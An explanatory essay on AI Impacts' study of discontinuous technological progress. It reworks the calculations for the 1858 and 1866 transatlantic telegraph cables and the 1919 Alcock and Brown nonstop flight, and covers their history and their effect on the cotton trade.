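# The transatlantic telegraph and the first nonstop transatlantic flight as cases of sudden technological progress

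## How AI Impacts measured jumps in Atlantic crossing speed

The first transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nonstop transatlantic flight are among the clearest recorded cases of sudden technological progress. Before 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship, and the fastest ships took more than a week. The first cable, completed that year, worked for about six weeks, and a permanent one followed in 1866. In June 1919, the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, equated the first cable with 2,085 years of ordinary progress, the second with 1,335 and the flight with 351.

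In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts studied technologies such as cables and aircraft mainly to learn whether AI is likely to advance abruptly on its way to human-level ability, a question on which people who think about AI disagree. The answer affects which research and which precautions make sense now. If advanced AI arrives abruptly, it arguably comes sooner than forecasters expect, shifts more power and is more dangerous. The researchers looked at how often other technologies had advanced abruptly, intending to use that frequency as a baseline and adjust it for whatever is special about AI. They also wanted to know whether any features of a technology help predict abrupt progress.

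Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the project's primary authors, and many others contributed. The project began in 2015. Different people used somewhat different methods until 2019, when the group tried to make them consistent across all the cases. Grace (2020) then reported the results of the expanded search in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Revisions since then have been slight. On the group's wiki, the main report (AI Impacts, 2015) and the account of the method (AI Impacts, 2019) were last updated on 8 March 2021, and the two pages on Atlantic messages and passengers on 23 April 2020. The wiki copies give the same figures as the originals.

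### From a new record to a number of years

A discontinuity, in the project's vocabulary, is progress on a metric far ahead of what its past trend predicted. The unit is years of progress at the past rate. A jump worth 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity, and a jump worth at least 100 years is a large one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation, which goes roughly like this:

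1. Choose a metric with usable historical data, for instance pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day.
2. List the records, meaning the best value that anyone is known to have reached at each date.
3. Decide whether the records so far look like a linear trend, which gains a fixed amount each year, or an exponential trend, which gains a fixed percentage each year.
4. Compute the past rate: the average progress per year between a chosen starting record and the last record before the jump.
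5. Work out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represents, and subtract the years that really passed.

For a linear trend, the last step is

**size in years = (new record − last record) / past rate − years elapsed**

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development then raises it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the records, so the size of the discontinuity depends on the ratio of the new record to the old one.

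Because the measure subtracts the elapsed years, it counts only progress that came early relative to the trend. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, its discontinuity is zero.

Steps 3 and 4 require a good deal of judgement. The researchers picked a starting record and drew the trend from there to the latest one, rather than fitting a line through all the data. They treated trends as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly had some other shape. They leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases and used a linear trend where the curve did not bend upwards. They generally kept the old trend after a single jump but started a new, faster one after two in a row.

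These choices can greatly change a result. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was a discontinuity of about 400 years in ship size if one expects exponential growth. But British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

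### Two definitions of speed

Both Atlantic metrics are average speeds in knots. (A knot is one nautical mile per hour, about 1.15 miles or 1.85 kilometres per hour.)

*Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (AI Impacts, 2019) defines passenger speed as the average speed of the fastest crossing by a real historical system that would very probably have delivered a person alive. A crossing could qualify with nobody on board, but every record crossing did carry someone.

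In *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* (2020), AI Impacts defined message speed as the distance across the Atlantic divided by the time needed to deliver a 140-character message. It again required a real system, but not that anyone had sent a message of exactly that length. The definition had to specify a length because a telegraph takes longer to send a longer text, while a ship carries a letter and a book equally fast. The group called its choice of 140 characters somewhat arbitrary. It also expected such a narrow metric to be more prone to jumps than the speed of messages in general, because it excludes technologies that work only on land or over short distances, such as chains of semaphore towers.

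For both metrics, AI Impacts used the route that the ship or aircraft actually took and did not estimate how fast a better route might have been. Measuring speed instead of days at sea roughly corrects for the length of the route. In May 1850, for example, the liner *Asia* went from Liverpool to Halifax in under nine days. That September, the *Pacific* took more than ten days to go from Liverpool to New York, but its route was about 500 nautical miles longer and it was slightly faster, at 12.46 knots to the *Asia*'s 12.25.

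### The ship records

Until 1858 a message could cross the ocean only as fast as the ship that carried it, so the two metrics share one set of data up to that year. The good data begin in 1841, and from then until 1909 the records come from an encyclopedia's list of Blue Riband holders. The Blue Riband was the unofficial title for the passenger liner with the fastest Atlantic crossing in regular service, and shipping lines competed for it. The series starts with the *Britannia*, which averaged 10.98 knots from Halifax to Liverpool in August 1841, and ends with the *Mauretania* at 26.06 knots in September 1909. With eastbound and westbound crossings counted together, liners set twelve successive records in the first fifteen years, the last of them the *Persia*'s 14.15 knots in 1856.

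This density matters because a gap in the data just before a jump can make steady progress look sudden. AI Impacts judged the Blue Riband series to be fairly accurate and complete for passenger steamships. Its main reservation was that some other kind of vessel may have been faster. Historians compiled the list afterwards from company archives and press reports, and they dispute a few entries. The disputed speeds tend to differ by a knot or less, which hardly matters for a jump as large as the one in 1919.

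The only discontinuity of ten years or more among the liners came in April 1884, when the *Oregon* crossed at 18.56 knots. This beat the previous record of 17.12 knots by 1.44 knots. The record had risen by about 0.144 knots a year since 1841, so the gain was equal to ten years of progress, just enough to count. But the *Oregon* had set the previous record herself on her eastbound crossing two weeks earlier, and nobody had improved the technology in between. The researchers did not treat the jump as a clear break from the trend, and a difference between two voyages of the same ship looks much more like ordinary variation than technological progress.

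AI Impacts had poor data for the years between 1493 and 1841. The fastest crossings it found came from a database of more than 36,000 slave voyages, which it combined with distances between ports. Only three of these voyages set records, and all three were far faster than the rest. The database may be wrong about them, or they may have involved unusual ships or circumstances. In the second case, ships on other business had probably already gone as fast, so the three voyages would not be records for shipping as a whole. Either way, AI Impacts could not tell from them when crossing speed rose, so it did not measure discontinuities in this period. The lack of a reported jump is therefore not evidence that progress was smooth. AI Impacts did use the slave voyages to estimate the long-run trend, and found the later discontinuities with or without the three outliers.

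### Columbus and the meaning of "robust"

The formula gives a size for almost any new record, including records that deserve little attention. The project's most extreme example among the Atlantic crossings is Christopher Columbus's second voyage, in 1493. It averaged 5.8 knots, up from 3.29 on his first voyage the year before. Under the formula, this is a discontinuity of 1,465 years, which is larger than the figure for the 1866 telegraph cable.

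The trend behind the number is based on two points: a speed of 2.72 knots in the year 999, during the age of Viking voyages, and 3.29 knots on Columbus's first crossing. The record rose by 21% in those 494 years, or about 0.04% a year. At that growth rate, a further rise of 76%, to 5.8 knots, takes about 1,470 years, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. A linear trend through the same two points gives about 2,170 years. The data don't strongly favour either estimate, and a single fast crossing in the intervening centuries would have changed both.

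AI Impacts attributed the jump after Columbus's first voyage entirely to factors other than technology. Crossing times vary, and the first voyage would probably not have been a record if more crossings had preceded it. On the later voyage, Columbus's crew had more experience and were heading for a place they knew existed, which they had first found by accident.

To deal with cases like this, a researcher judged whether each discontinuity was a clear break from a well-established trend, which the project called a robust discontinuity. A jump measured against sparse, noisy or inconsistent data did not qualify, however many years the formula assigned to it. Columbus's second voyage is therefore a large discontinuity but not a robust one. The two telegraph cables and the 1919 flight are large and robust. These labels are ultimately Grace's opinion, but the project published them case by case,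 so readers can disagree with particular ones.

### What the search found, and how much the counts can bear

The project examined 38 trends in 21 case studies, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The counts were as follows.

| | All discontinuities | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
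| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Ten events account for the 14 large robust discontinuities, because one event can cause discontinuities in several metrics. Four of the ten came from just three trends, which track how fast messages, passengers and military payloads could cross the Atlantic. The two cables appear in the message trend, and the nonstop flight appears in the passenger and payload trends. The fourth event is the first intercontinental missile, of 1957.

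That concentration makes the 32% less robust than it looks. The passenger and military trends share their ship records and the 1919 flight, so they are hardly independent evidence. Without the three Atlantic trends, the share falls to 9 of 35, or 26%. Counting by case study instead of by trend raises it to 9 of 21, or 43%. Results also varied by type of metric. Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while all other trends averaged 0.7.

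A bigger problem is how the researchers chose the trends. They gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then pursued the suggestions for which they could find data, and left around fifty unexamined or unfinished. They excluded metrics that someone could construct just to contain a jump, or that nobody cares about (their example is the number of live fish in Times Square). Still, the procedure favoured trends with large discontinuities, and AI Impacts offered its result only as a loose upper bound on their frequency in similar technologies. Even that bound is approximate, because the researchers studied some trends for fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

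One rough check suggests that the selection had a large effect. *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on a separate look at 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big discontinuity. If a third of those 12 proved large and robust on closer study, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure. The one-third is a guess, so the 8% is very uncertain, but one would expect the share to be lower than AI Impacts' figure.

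The project's 32% figure is the chance that a trend had a large robust discontinuity at some point in the period studied, which for some trends spans thousands of years. The average rate for each trend was about 0.001 per year, or one in a thousand years. Yet these discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that they are more common than she had previously thought, though still not that common. She expected many small errors in the data, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

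Others have since used the search much as the group intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites it as evidence that large jumps are rare in fields where people are already working hard to improve performance, so the base rate for a jump in AI is fairly low. An upper bound on the frequency of jumps is enough for that argument, because the true frequency can't be higher. The paper acknowledges that the comparison with past technologies may fail if AI research goes through a large enough paradigm change, and counting historical trends can't determine whether that will happen.

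## The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866

### Laying the cables

In October 1856 the American paper merchant Cyrus Field and the British telegraph promoter John Watkins Brett registered the Atlantic Telegraph Company in London. They planned a cable of nearly 2,000 miles between Ireland and Newfoundland, more than six times as long as any laid before, and promised investors it would be working by the next summer. The cable snapped twice in August 1857 and three more times in June 1858. The sixth attempt succeeded on 5 August 1858, to almost everyone's surprise.

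On 16 August, Queen Victoria sent President James Buchanan a 98-word greeting, which took about 16 hours to get through. Americans celebrated in the streets, and fireworks in New York set fire to City Hall. But the cable was already failing by 1 September, when the city honoured Field with a parade and a banquet. During the celebrations, someone handed him a garbled telegram from Europe, according to Family Tree Magazine's *History Matters*.

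Accounts differ on how long the 1858 cable worked. AI Impacts' case study gives six weeks, while Grace gives about a month. The historian Bruce Hunt (2020) supports Grace's figure in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, reporting that the cable was effectively dead by early September, after about four weeks of fitful service. Counting from the Queen's message gives two and a half to three weeks, which may explain the shorter estimates.

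The next serious attempt came in 1865, when the *Great Eastern*, the huge steamship launched in 1858, was available. For the first cable, two warships had each carried half, because no ship could hold all of it. The 1865 cable broke after the *Great Eastern* had laid more than a thousand miles, and the crew lost the end at sea. In 1866 the ship successfully laid a new cable, and the first message passed on 28 July. The *Great Eastern* then recovered the cable lost the year before, giving the two continents two permanent lines.

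### Why the first cable was slow

A submarine cable is a copper wire inside a layer of insulation, which in the 1850s was a natural latex called gutta-percha. The wire and the seawater outside act like the two plates of a very long capacitor. Current entering one end has to charge the cable along the way, so the signal arrives late and as a gradual swell instead of a crisp pulse. Telegraphers called this effect retardation. If an operator sends pulses too quickly, they run together and become unreadable.

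William Thomson, a Glasgow professor who later became Lord Kelvin, published a theory of it in 1855. The delay before a detectable current arrives is proportional to the cable's total resistance and to its total capacitance, as Europhysics News (2004) explains. Both totals grow with length, so

**delay ∝ (resistance per mile × length) × (capacitance per mile × length)**

and a cable twice as long has four times the delay. Thickness helps. If the wire and its insulation both become six times as thick, the capacitance per mile stays the same but the resistance per mile falls by a factor of 36. That is just enough to offset a sixfold increase in length, but it takes 36 times as much copper and gutta-percha per mile.

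Thomson applied this to a 300-mile cable across the Black Sea, which carried no more than five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long and would work at one thirty-sixth of the speed, or about eight words an hour. Even investors who couldn't follow his differential equations could understand this comparison.

The company's answer came from Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments and soon became its electrician. He called Thomson's law of squares "a fiction of the schools". In 1856 he reported that a current took 0.08 seconds to reach the far end of an 83-mile wire, 0.79 seconds at 498 miles and 1.42 seconds at 1,020 miles. From 498 to 1,020 miles the delay roughly doubled, whereas Thomson's law implied that it would increase by a factor of about four. Doubling the length also reduced the number of distinct pulses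 per unit of time from 350 to 270, whereas the law implied fewer than 90. When Whitehouse sent the current along three wires at once, the delay increased.

Thomson correctly replied to the last experiment that three separately insulated wires have a third of the resistance of one wire but three times the capacitance. The product, and therefore the predicted delay, stays the same, so three such wires are no substitute for one thick wire. He suggested that the extra delay came from the battery running down faster. On the other measurements, he argued that the simple square law holds only for particular ways of sending and detecting a signal, and that his full theory fitted Whitehouse's numbers after allowing for the batteries and instruments.

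But he also conceded that the Black Sea line was slow mainly because its instruments were badly chosen and adjusted, a judgement that Hunt (1996), in *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse*, shares. Thomson now calculated that an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness could carry 17 letters a minute, or about 170 words an hour. That was fast enough to be profitable, and in December 1856 he joined the company's board.

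The law of squares therefore explains why a long, thin cable had to be slow, but not why the Queen's message took 16 hours. It went at about six words an hour, less than a twentieth of Thomson's estimate. In a test in July 1857, with the cable still aboard the ships, operators got 20 words through 2,500 miles of it in 16 minutes, or 75 words an hour. A year later, most of the same cable was on the seabed and carried messages about twelve times more slowly. The signals had become so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast*.

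Some of the damage happened before the cable was laid. At the factory in Greenwich, half of the cable sat in the sun on unusually hot days, and the gutta-percha insulation melted in many miles of it. Workers replaced the worst lengths, but where the insulation had only softened, the copper often settled off-centre, leaving it thinly covered on one side. Over the following winter the company stored the cable in open sheds, where Whitehouse repeatedly cut and spliced it for his experiments and nobody could test it under water.

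Whitehouse then sent signals through the finished cable using huge induction coils, at thousands of volts according to PBS. Thomson preferred to use very small currents and detect them with the sensitive mirror galvanometer he had built, in which a current slightly turns a tiny mirror and so moves a spot of light. The company dismissed Whitehouse less than two weeks after the landing and put Thomson in charge at the Irish end, but the insulation kept failing. The high voltages very likely hastened the cable's failure, though the insulation was so poor that it is unclear how long the cable would have lasted without them.

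Whitehouse also gets more blame than he deserves for the thin wire. The conductor weighed 107 pounds per nautical mile, while PBS says Thomson and the chief engineer, Charles Bright, recommended 392. PBS attributes the choice to Whitehouse, but in Hunt's account a committee of Field, Brett and an iron dealer settled the design within days of asking for tenders, largely because of cost, mechanical strength and the promised date. Whitehouse had preferred a version with somewhat more insulation, and he later said that when he asked for three months of testing, Field answered "Pooh, nonsense". But Whitehouse's experiments had made a thin wire look harmless, and the physicist Michael Faraday mistakenly backed the same view.

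The company had raised £350,000. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million, close to what the Atlantic project eventually cost. The 1866 cable was about twice as heavy as the first. By then engineers had also adopted much of Thomson's programme of precise resistance measurements, common electrical units and strict quality control during manufacture, so they could find faulty cable before laying it.

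### Reworking the two jumps

The ship record rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 in 1856, a gain of 3.17 knots in 15 years, or 0.211 knots a year. AI Impacts puts the first cable at about 455 knots. One can roughly reproduce that speed from the Queen's message: 140 characters are about 25 words, which at six words an hour take about four hours, and 1,800 nautical miles in four hours is 450 knots. The gain of 441 knots equals 2,085 years of progress at the old rate. (Subtracting the two years since the last ship record gives 2,083, so the published figure seems to leave them in.)

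The 1866 cable's speed was about 35,381 knots, so it could carry the same message in roughly three minutes. The past rate of progress, now measured from the 1841 ship to the 1858 cable, was about 26 knots a year. At that rate, the gain of 34,926 knots over the 1858 cable equals about 1,330 years of progress after subtracting the eight years that passed. The published figure is 1,335, and the difference is within rounding.

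| | Record before and after (knots) | Increase | Linear trend (years) | Exponential trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 cable | 14.15 to 455 | 32-fold | 2,085 | 203 |
| 1866 cable | 455 to 35,381 | 78-fold | 1,330 | 12 |
| 1866 cable, leaving out the 1858 one | 14.15 to 35,381 | 2,500-fold | 167,000 | 453 |

The exponential figures and the whole bottom row are recalculations from the project's data, not results that AI Impacts published.

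The second cable improved on the first by a larger factor than the first had improved on ships, and its gain in knots was about 79 times as large. It still represents fewer years of progress at the past rate, because the 1858 cable had made that rate about 124 times as steep. If the first cable had broken a sixth time, the second would have represented 167,000 years of progress with the same performance. The first cable's effect on the trend matters even more if the trend is exponential. Ship speeds had grown by 1.7% a year, but a curve from the 1841 ship to the 1858 cable grows by about 25% a year. At that pace a 78-fold improvement takes 20 years, eight of which had passed, so the 1866 cable only just counts as a moderate discontinuity.

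Neither trend through the 1858 point fits the earlier records. The straight line implies a record of about 400 knots in 1856, and the exponential curve about 295, when the fastest liner managed 14. The size of the 1866 jump therefore depends mostly on how one treats a cable that worked for a month. The estimate for the 1858 jump has a much better basis, because it uses a dozen ship records, and it exceeds 100 years whether the trend is linear or exponential.

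The size of each jump depends on which message one times. Buchanan's 149-word reply took only ten hours, more than twice the rate of the Queen's message. If that reply set the record, the first cable reached about 1,100 knots. Measured against a linear trend, its jump then grows to roughly 5,200 years of progress, while the 1866 jump shrinks to about 520 years.

The results change again if progress is measured in hours instead of knots. Between 1841 and 1856, liners cut the time for a given distance by about 22%. If that trend in hours saved is extended linearly, the 1858 cable was about 48 years ahead and the 1866 cable was not ahead at all, since it could save at most the four hours that the first cable had needed. (These figures are also recalculations.) However, the trend reaches a crossing time of zero about 52 years after 1856, so no jump in 1858 could have been much bigger. Linear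 trends in speed have the opposite problem, because they give enormous scores to improvements that save a few hours. Exponential trends avoid both problems because speed and time give the same answer in logarithms, so 203 years is probably the more informative figure for the first cable.

### Short messages and long ones

All of these figures are for a text of 140 characters. For longer texts, the first cable soon lost its advantage over ships. At the rate of the Queen's message, 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, and Grace notes that a ship would have been faster for texts beyond about that length. At the rate of Buchanan's reply, the threshold is about 3,400 words. For the 1866 cable, the speed in AI Impacts' data implies about eight words a minute, so a ship would have been faster only above roughly 110,000 words, the length of a substantial book.

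Even a slow cable could be very valuable for the right message. On 31 August 1858 the British army used the cable to send telegrams of only about ten words each, cancelling orders for two regiments in Canada to return home. The authorities estimated that this saved £50,000 to £60,000.

Engineers often rate communication links by multiplying the information they carry per second by the distance they carry it. On this measure, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. The page has carried a warning since January 2023 that it contains uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion.

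The result also depends on the trend. Optical fibre is 27 years ahead of an ordinary exponential trend, but the jump disappears under a trend whose growth rate also rises exponentially, which fits the data better. The researchers took their data from a published graph of broad types of technology that omits many smaller improvements, so it is unlikely to show the effect of a single cable.

The law of squares, however, gives a reason to expect little from the first Atlantic cable on this measure. Doubling the length of a given type of cable cuts its signalling rate to a quarter, so rate times distance falls by half. The Black Sea cable carried five words a minute over 300 miles, or 1,500 word-miles per minute, compared with about 200 for the 1858 Atlantic cable. The 1866 cable improved on both, reaching about 16,000, but Thomson calculated that with good instruments the Black Sea line could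 have carried about 100 words a minute, or 30,000 word-miles per minute.

So the cables were a sudden advance in getting short messages across the Atlantic, but much less of one in telegraphy as a whole. Whether the narrower metric deserves attention depends on how much people valued getting short messages sooner, and there is good evidence on that for the 1866 cable.

### What the 1866 cable did to the cotton trade

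Cotton made up more than half of American exports in the mid-nineteenth century, and merchants who bought it in New York had to guess what it would fetch in Liverpool. According to LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018), strong demand from cotton mills pushed up the Liverpool price on 30 September 1865, but New York prices did not rise until a steamship brought the news on 9 October. Merchants then shipped an unusually large quantity of cotton.

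To measure how much such delays mattered, Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected newspaper reports for 604 working days, from a year before the 1866 cable opened to a year after. She used them to find daily prices for the same grade of cotton in New York and Liverpool, daily shipments from New York to Liverpool, and the age of the latest news from across the Atlantic.

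| Daily average | Before the cable | After the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Age of news (working days) | 10.03 | 1.31 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Cotton shipped (bales) | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35% and its variance by 93%. Average exports rose by 37%, and their variance more than doubled, because merchants could now respond to demand as it changed.

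A before-and-after comparison is risky here because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin. But the evidence that the cable caused most of the change is fairly convincing, for two reasons. First, merchants could hardly have planned around the date the cable opened, because few people were confident that the 1866 attempt would work after nearly ten years of failures, and the weather determined when the ship would arrive. Second, the age of news also varied for reasons unrelated to the cable's opening, since bad weather slowed the steamships and the cable occasionally broke down. Steinwender found larger price deviations when news was older, even within each of the periods before and after July 1866. The fall in the average gap was also nearly unchanged when she subtracted transport costs, controlled for cotton supply and left out about four weeks in May 1866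 when exporting was unprofitable, although those weeks accounted for about a third of the fall in variance.

Merchants experienced a much smaller improvement than the one in the speed record. For a 140-character message, the 1866 cable was about 2,500 times as fast as the best liner of 1856, but the average age of news fell by a factor of less than eight. Land telegraphs had already shortened part of the journey before the cable, and clerks still had to retransmit each message at several stations between Britain and New York after it was laid.

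For the same reason, the 78-fold gain in speed over the first cable would have meant little to someone waiting for a single price, which would have arrived the same day or the next either way. Capacity and reliability mattered more. At the speed of the Queen's message, the 1858 cable could have carried about 150 words a day for everyone on both continents, and Steinwender describes it as too slow for commercial purposes. The 1866 cable could carry nearly 12,000 words a day, and technicians usually repaired its breakdowns within a couple of days.

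Using a model of how merchants forecast demand, Steinwender estimated that the cable's benefit equaled 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of that came from shipping cotton at better times, and the rest from shipping more of it. The price gap shrank about as much as it would have if a 7% tariff had been abolished. These effects are large given that the cable did not speed up shipping, but the estimates cover only one commodity over two years, when the harvest was still only about half its pre-war size. They also leave out slower consequences, such as the growth of cotton futures trading over the following decade, once news could travel faster than cargo.

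## The nonstop flight of 1919

In early 1919 people still had to cross the Atlantic by ship, although cables carried news across it. The speed record was the 26.06 knots that the *Mauretania* had averaged almost ten years before. Alcock and Brown, whose flight would beat that record, travelled to North America that spring aboard the same liner.

### The prize and the race

In April 1913 the *Daily Mail*, a London newspaper, offered £10,000 for the first aeroplane flight between North America and Britain or Ireland completed within 72 consecutive hours. The organisers suspended the contest during the First World War and reopened it in 1918. By May 1919 several British crews were waiting in Newfoundland for good weather.

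When an American flying boat reached the Azores, two of the crews decided to leave at once in bad conditions, hoping Britain would still be first across. Both attempts failed on 18 May. Raynham and Morgan crashed on take-off, while Hawker and Grieve came down about halfway across with engine trouble and survived. A third team, from the aircraft maker Handley Page, was still testing its machine when Alcock and Brown left.

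*Flying the Atlantic in Sixteen Hours* (Brown and Bott, 1920) describes the winning aircraft as a standard Vickers Vimy, a twin-engined bomber, with extra fuel tanks in place of its bombs and bombing gear. Finding somewhere to take off was one of the harder problems. The Vimy needed a run of about 500 yards, which the team got only by joining five fields and having thirty labourers clear boulders, walls and fences.

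The two men left on the afternoon of 14 June with 870 gallons of petrol. Their radio transmitter soon failed. For most of the way they flew in or between clouds, so Brown could rarely see the sun, the stars or the sea. Around sunrise Alcock lost his sense of level inside a cloud, and the aircraft stalled and spun down from almost 4,000 feet. When he regained control, they were less than 100 feet above the water and pointing back towards America. Later, ice jammed the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that control roll) for about an hour, and Brown repeatedly climbed out of the cockpit to wipe snow off a fuel gauge.

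They crossed the Irish coast at 8:25 the next morning and landed near Clifden at 8:40, in a bog they had mistaken for a smooth field. The Vimy's nose was buried in the bog, but neither man was seriously hurt. They had been in the air for 16 hours and 28 minutes and still had enough petrol for another ten hours.

### Checking the speed and the size of the jump

Brown and Bott give the distance from coast to coast as 1,680 nautical miles and the time as 15 hours and 57 minutes, an average of 105.3 knots. The book gives 105 to 106 knots, and AI Impacts used the upper figure. Brown's best in-flight measurement of their position, from two stars shortly after midnight, also gave an average of 106 knots up to that point. Other reasonable choices give slightly lower speeds. The average is 103 knots with a commonly quoted distance of 1,890 land miles or, alternatively, 102 knots if the flight is timed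 from take-off to landing.

Liner speeds had risen from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 26.06 in 1909, or about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, the Vimy's gain of 80 knots would have taken 361 years. Nearly ten years had passed since 1909, which leaves the published figure of 351 years. An error of one knot in the Vimy's speed would change this figure by only four or five years.

If the trend is exponential, the jump is much smaller. The liners' record had grown by about 1.3% a year, and at that pace a fourfold increase takes 111 years, so the flight was about 101 years ahead. (This is a recalculation from the project's data, not a figure that AI Impacts published.) The flight barely qualifies as a large discontinuity. At any speed below about 104.8 knots it would be a moderate one, so the classification depends on which of the distances and times above is used.

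Brown and Bott credit a strong following wind for much of the flight's speed. Near Ireland, Brown measured 110 knots over the water with a 30-knot wind partly behind them, which implies about 89 knots through the air. This is a single reading, but it gives a rough idea of how fast the Vimy could have flown on a calm day.

| Trend assumed for liners | Years ahead at 106 knots | Years ahead at 89 knots |
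|---|---|---|
| Linear in speed | 351 | 275 |
| Exponential | 101 | 87 |
| Linear in hours per crossing | 28 | 25 |

Only the 351 is AI Impacts' own figure. No jump in 1919 could have scored more than about 40 years in the last row, which also had an upper limit for the cables.

The evidence for a linear trend in speed is fairly good. Liners gained 0.21 knots a year before 1856 and 0.22 afterwards, while their percentage growth slowed from 1.7% a year to about 1.2%. The final record-holding liner, the *United States* of 1952, crossed in three days, 10 hours and 40 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic* (2018). Over a course of about 2,940 nautical miles, its average speed was 35.6 knots. The linear trend from 1841 to 1909 predicts 35.5 knots for 1952, and the exponential trend predicts about 45.

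The figure of 351 years is a reasonable estimate of how long ships would have taken to reach the Vimy's speed at their previous rate of improvement. It is a worse measure of how much the flight improved travel, because it is large partly due to how slowly ships were improving.

### Two other crossings that summer

The flying boat that had reached the Azores, the US Navy's NC-4, flew on to Lisbon on 27 May and became the first aircraft to cross the Atlantic. It doesn't appear among the speed records because, as Grace notes, the crossing took more than ten days.

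Most of that time went on repairs, rest and waiting. The NC-4 took 10 days and 22 hours to get from Newfoundland to Lisbon but spent less than 27 hours of it flying. Its longest flight, from Newfoundland to the Azores, covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours. Over the route of roughly 2,100 nautical miles, it averaged about 79 knots in the air and about 8 knots including stops, which was slower than the *Britannia* in 1841.

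Counting stops therefore determines which aircraft made the jump. If only travelling time counted, the NC-4 would have been about 230 years ahead of the liners, and the Vimy would have improved on a record already set by an aeroplane. Counting stops is sensible in a measure of how fast a person can get across, but it makes the result depend on how long repairs took. With two days of stops instead of more than nine, the NC-4 would have averaged about 28 knots, almost exactly the liners' trend for 1919. The first flight across the Atlantic would then have set a new record without being a discontinuity.

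In July the British airship R34 flew from Scotland to New York and back to England. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *R34's Experiences* (1919), it travelled 3,430 sea miles on the way out, from 1:42 a.m. on 2 July to 9:05 a.m. on 6 July. With the five-hour time difference, that is about 108 hours, the figure also given in The Spectator (1921). The airship therefore averaged about 32 knots, faster than any liner of the time, but it arrived with only 10 gallons of petrol left. The return took 75 hours, an average of at least about 40 knots, based on the straight-line distance of about 3,000 nautical miles.

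Neither of the R34's trips set a record, because the Vimy had flown three weeks earlier. If the R34's outward trip had come before the Vimy's flight, it would have been a discontinuity of 16 years. The Vimy would then have been 278 years ahead, measured from the R34's speed and using the slightly faster past rate of progress that included the airship's trip. If the return trip had also come before the Vimy's flight, there would have been three jumps instead of one, of roughly 16, 32 and 174 years. On an exponential trend, the outward trip alone would have reduced the Vimy's lead from 101 years to 88.

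The 1919 jump is still real, since the Vimy remains more than a century ahead of the linear trend in all of these orderings. But a difference of a few weeks in the timetable could have halved the published number, even with the same machines.

### What followed

The next record in the data is 138 knots, in 1937. From 1919 to 1937, the record rose by about 1.8 knots a year, roughly eight times the liners' rate. In percentage terms, it grew only slightly faster, by about 1.5% a year compared with 1.3% for the liners. The 1.8-knot and 1.5% figures are based on only the 1919 and 1937 flights, so they show little about progress between those years.

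Faster growth came afterwards. AI Impacts found four more discontinuities, all moderate:

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (knots) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

The researchers didn't class any of these as robust because there were so few records to compare them with. The data also have a 15-year gap just before Concorde. To check how much a missing record could matter, AI Impacts used the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, made in 1979 by a 1965 aircraft. If a plane had already flown that fast in 1965, Concorde would still have been about 20 years ahead.

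The sizes are small partly because the Vimy, like the first cable, had greatly increased the past rate of progress. At the liners' rate, the Condor's 36-knot gain would have equaled about 160 years of progress.

Ordinary travellers did not benefit from this speed for a long time. Brown and Bott saw no immediate prospect of an air service between Europe and America. They considered aircraft with one or two engines altogether unsuitable for ocean crossings, because an engine failure would probably be fatal and the fuel left room for only two or three people. They expected the first regular services to use airships much larger than the R34, which had carried about 30 people and flown home safely after one of its five engines broke down. Rudyard Kipling also preferred airships, according to a letter at the front of *The Log of H.M.A. R34*, Maitland's account of his time aboard as an air force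 officer.

The liner records come from ships in regular passenger service, while the Vimy was a stripped-out bomber that made the trip once. AI Impacts' definition of passenger speed allows such a flight to count, though the spin and the ice give some reason to doubt that the people aboard were very likely to survive. A metric restricted to regular services would still show a jump, but decades later. The fastest liner of 1952 took nearly 83 hours. IEEE Spectrum describes a brief era of piston-engined airliners that took 14 hours or more, followed by regular jet flights in under eight hours by 1958.

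### Why the jump happened

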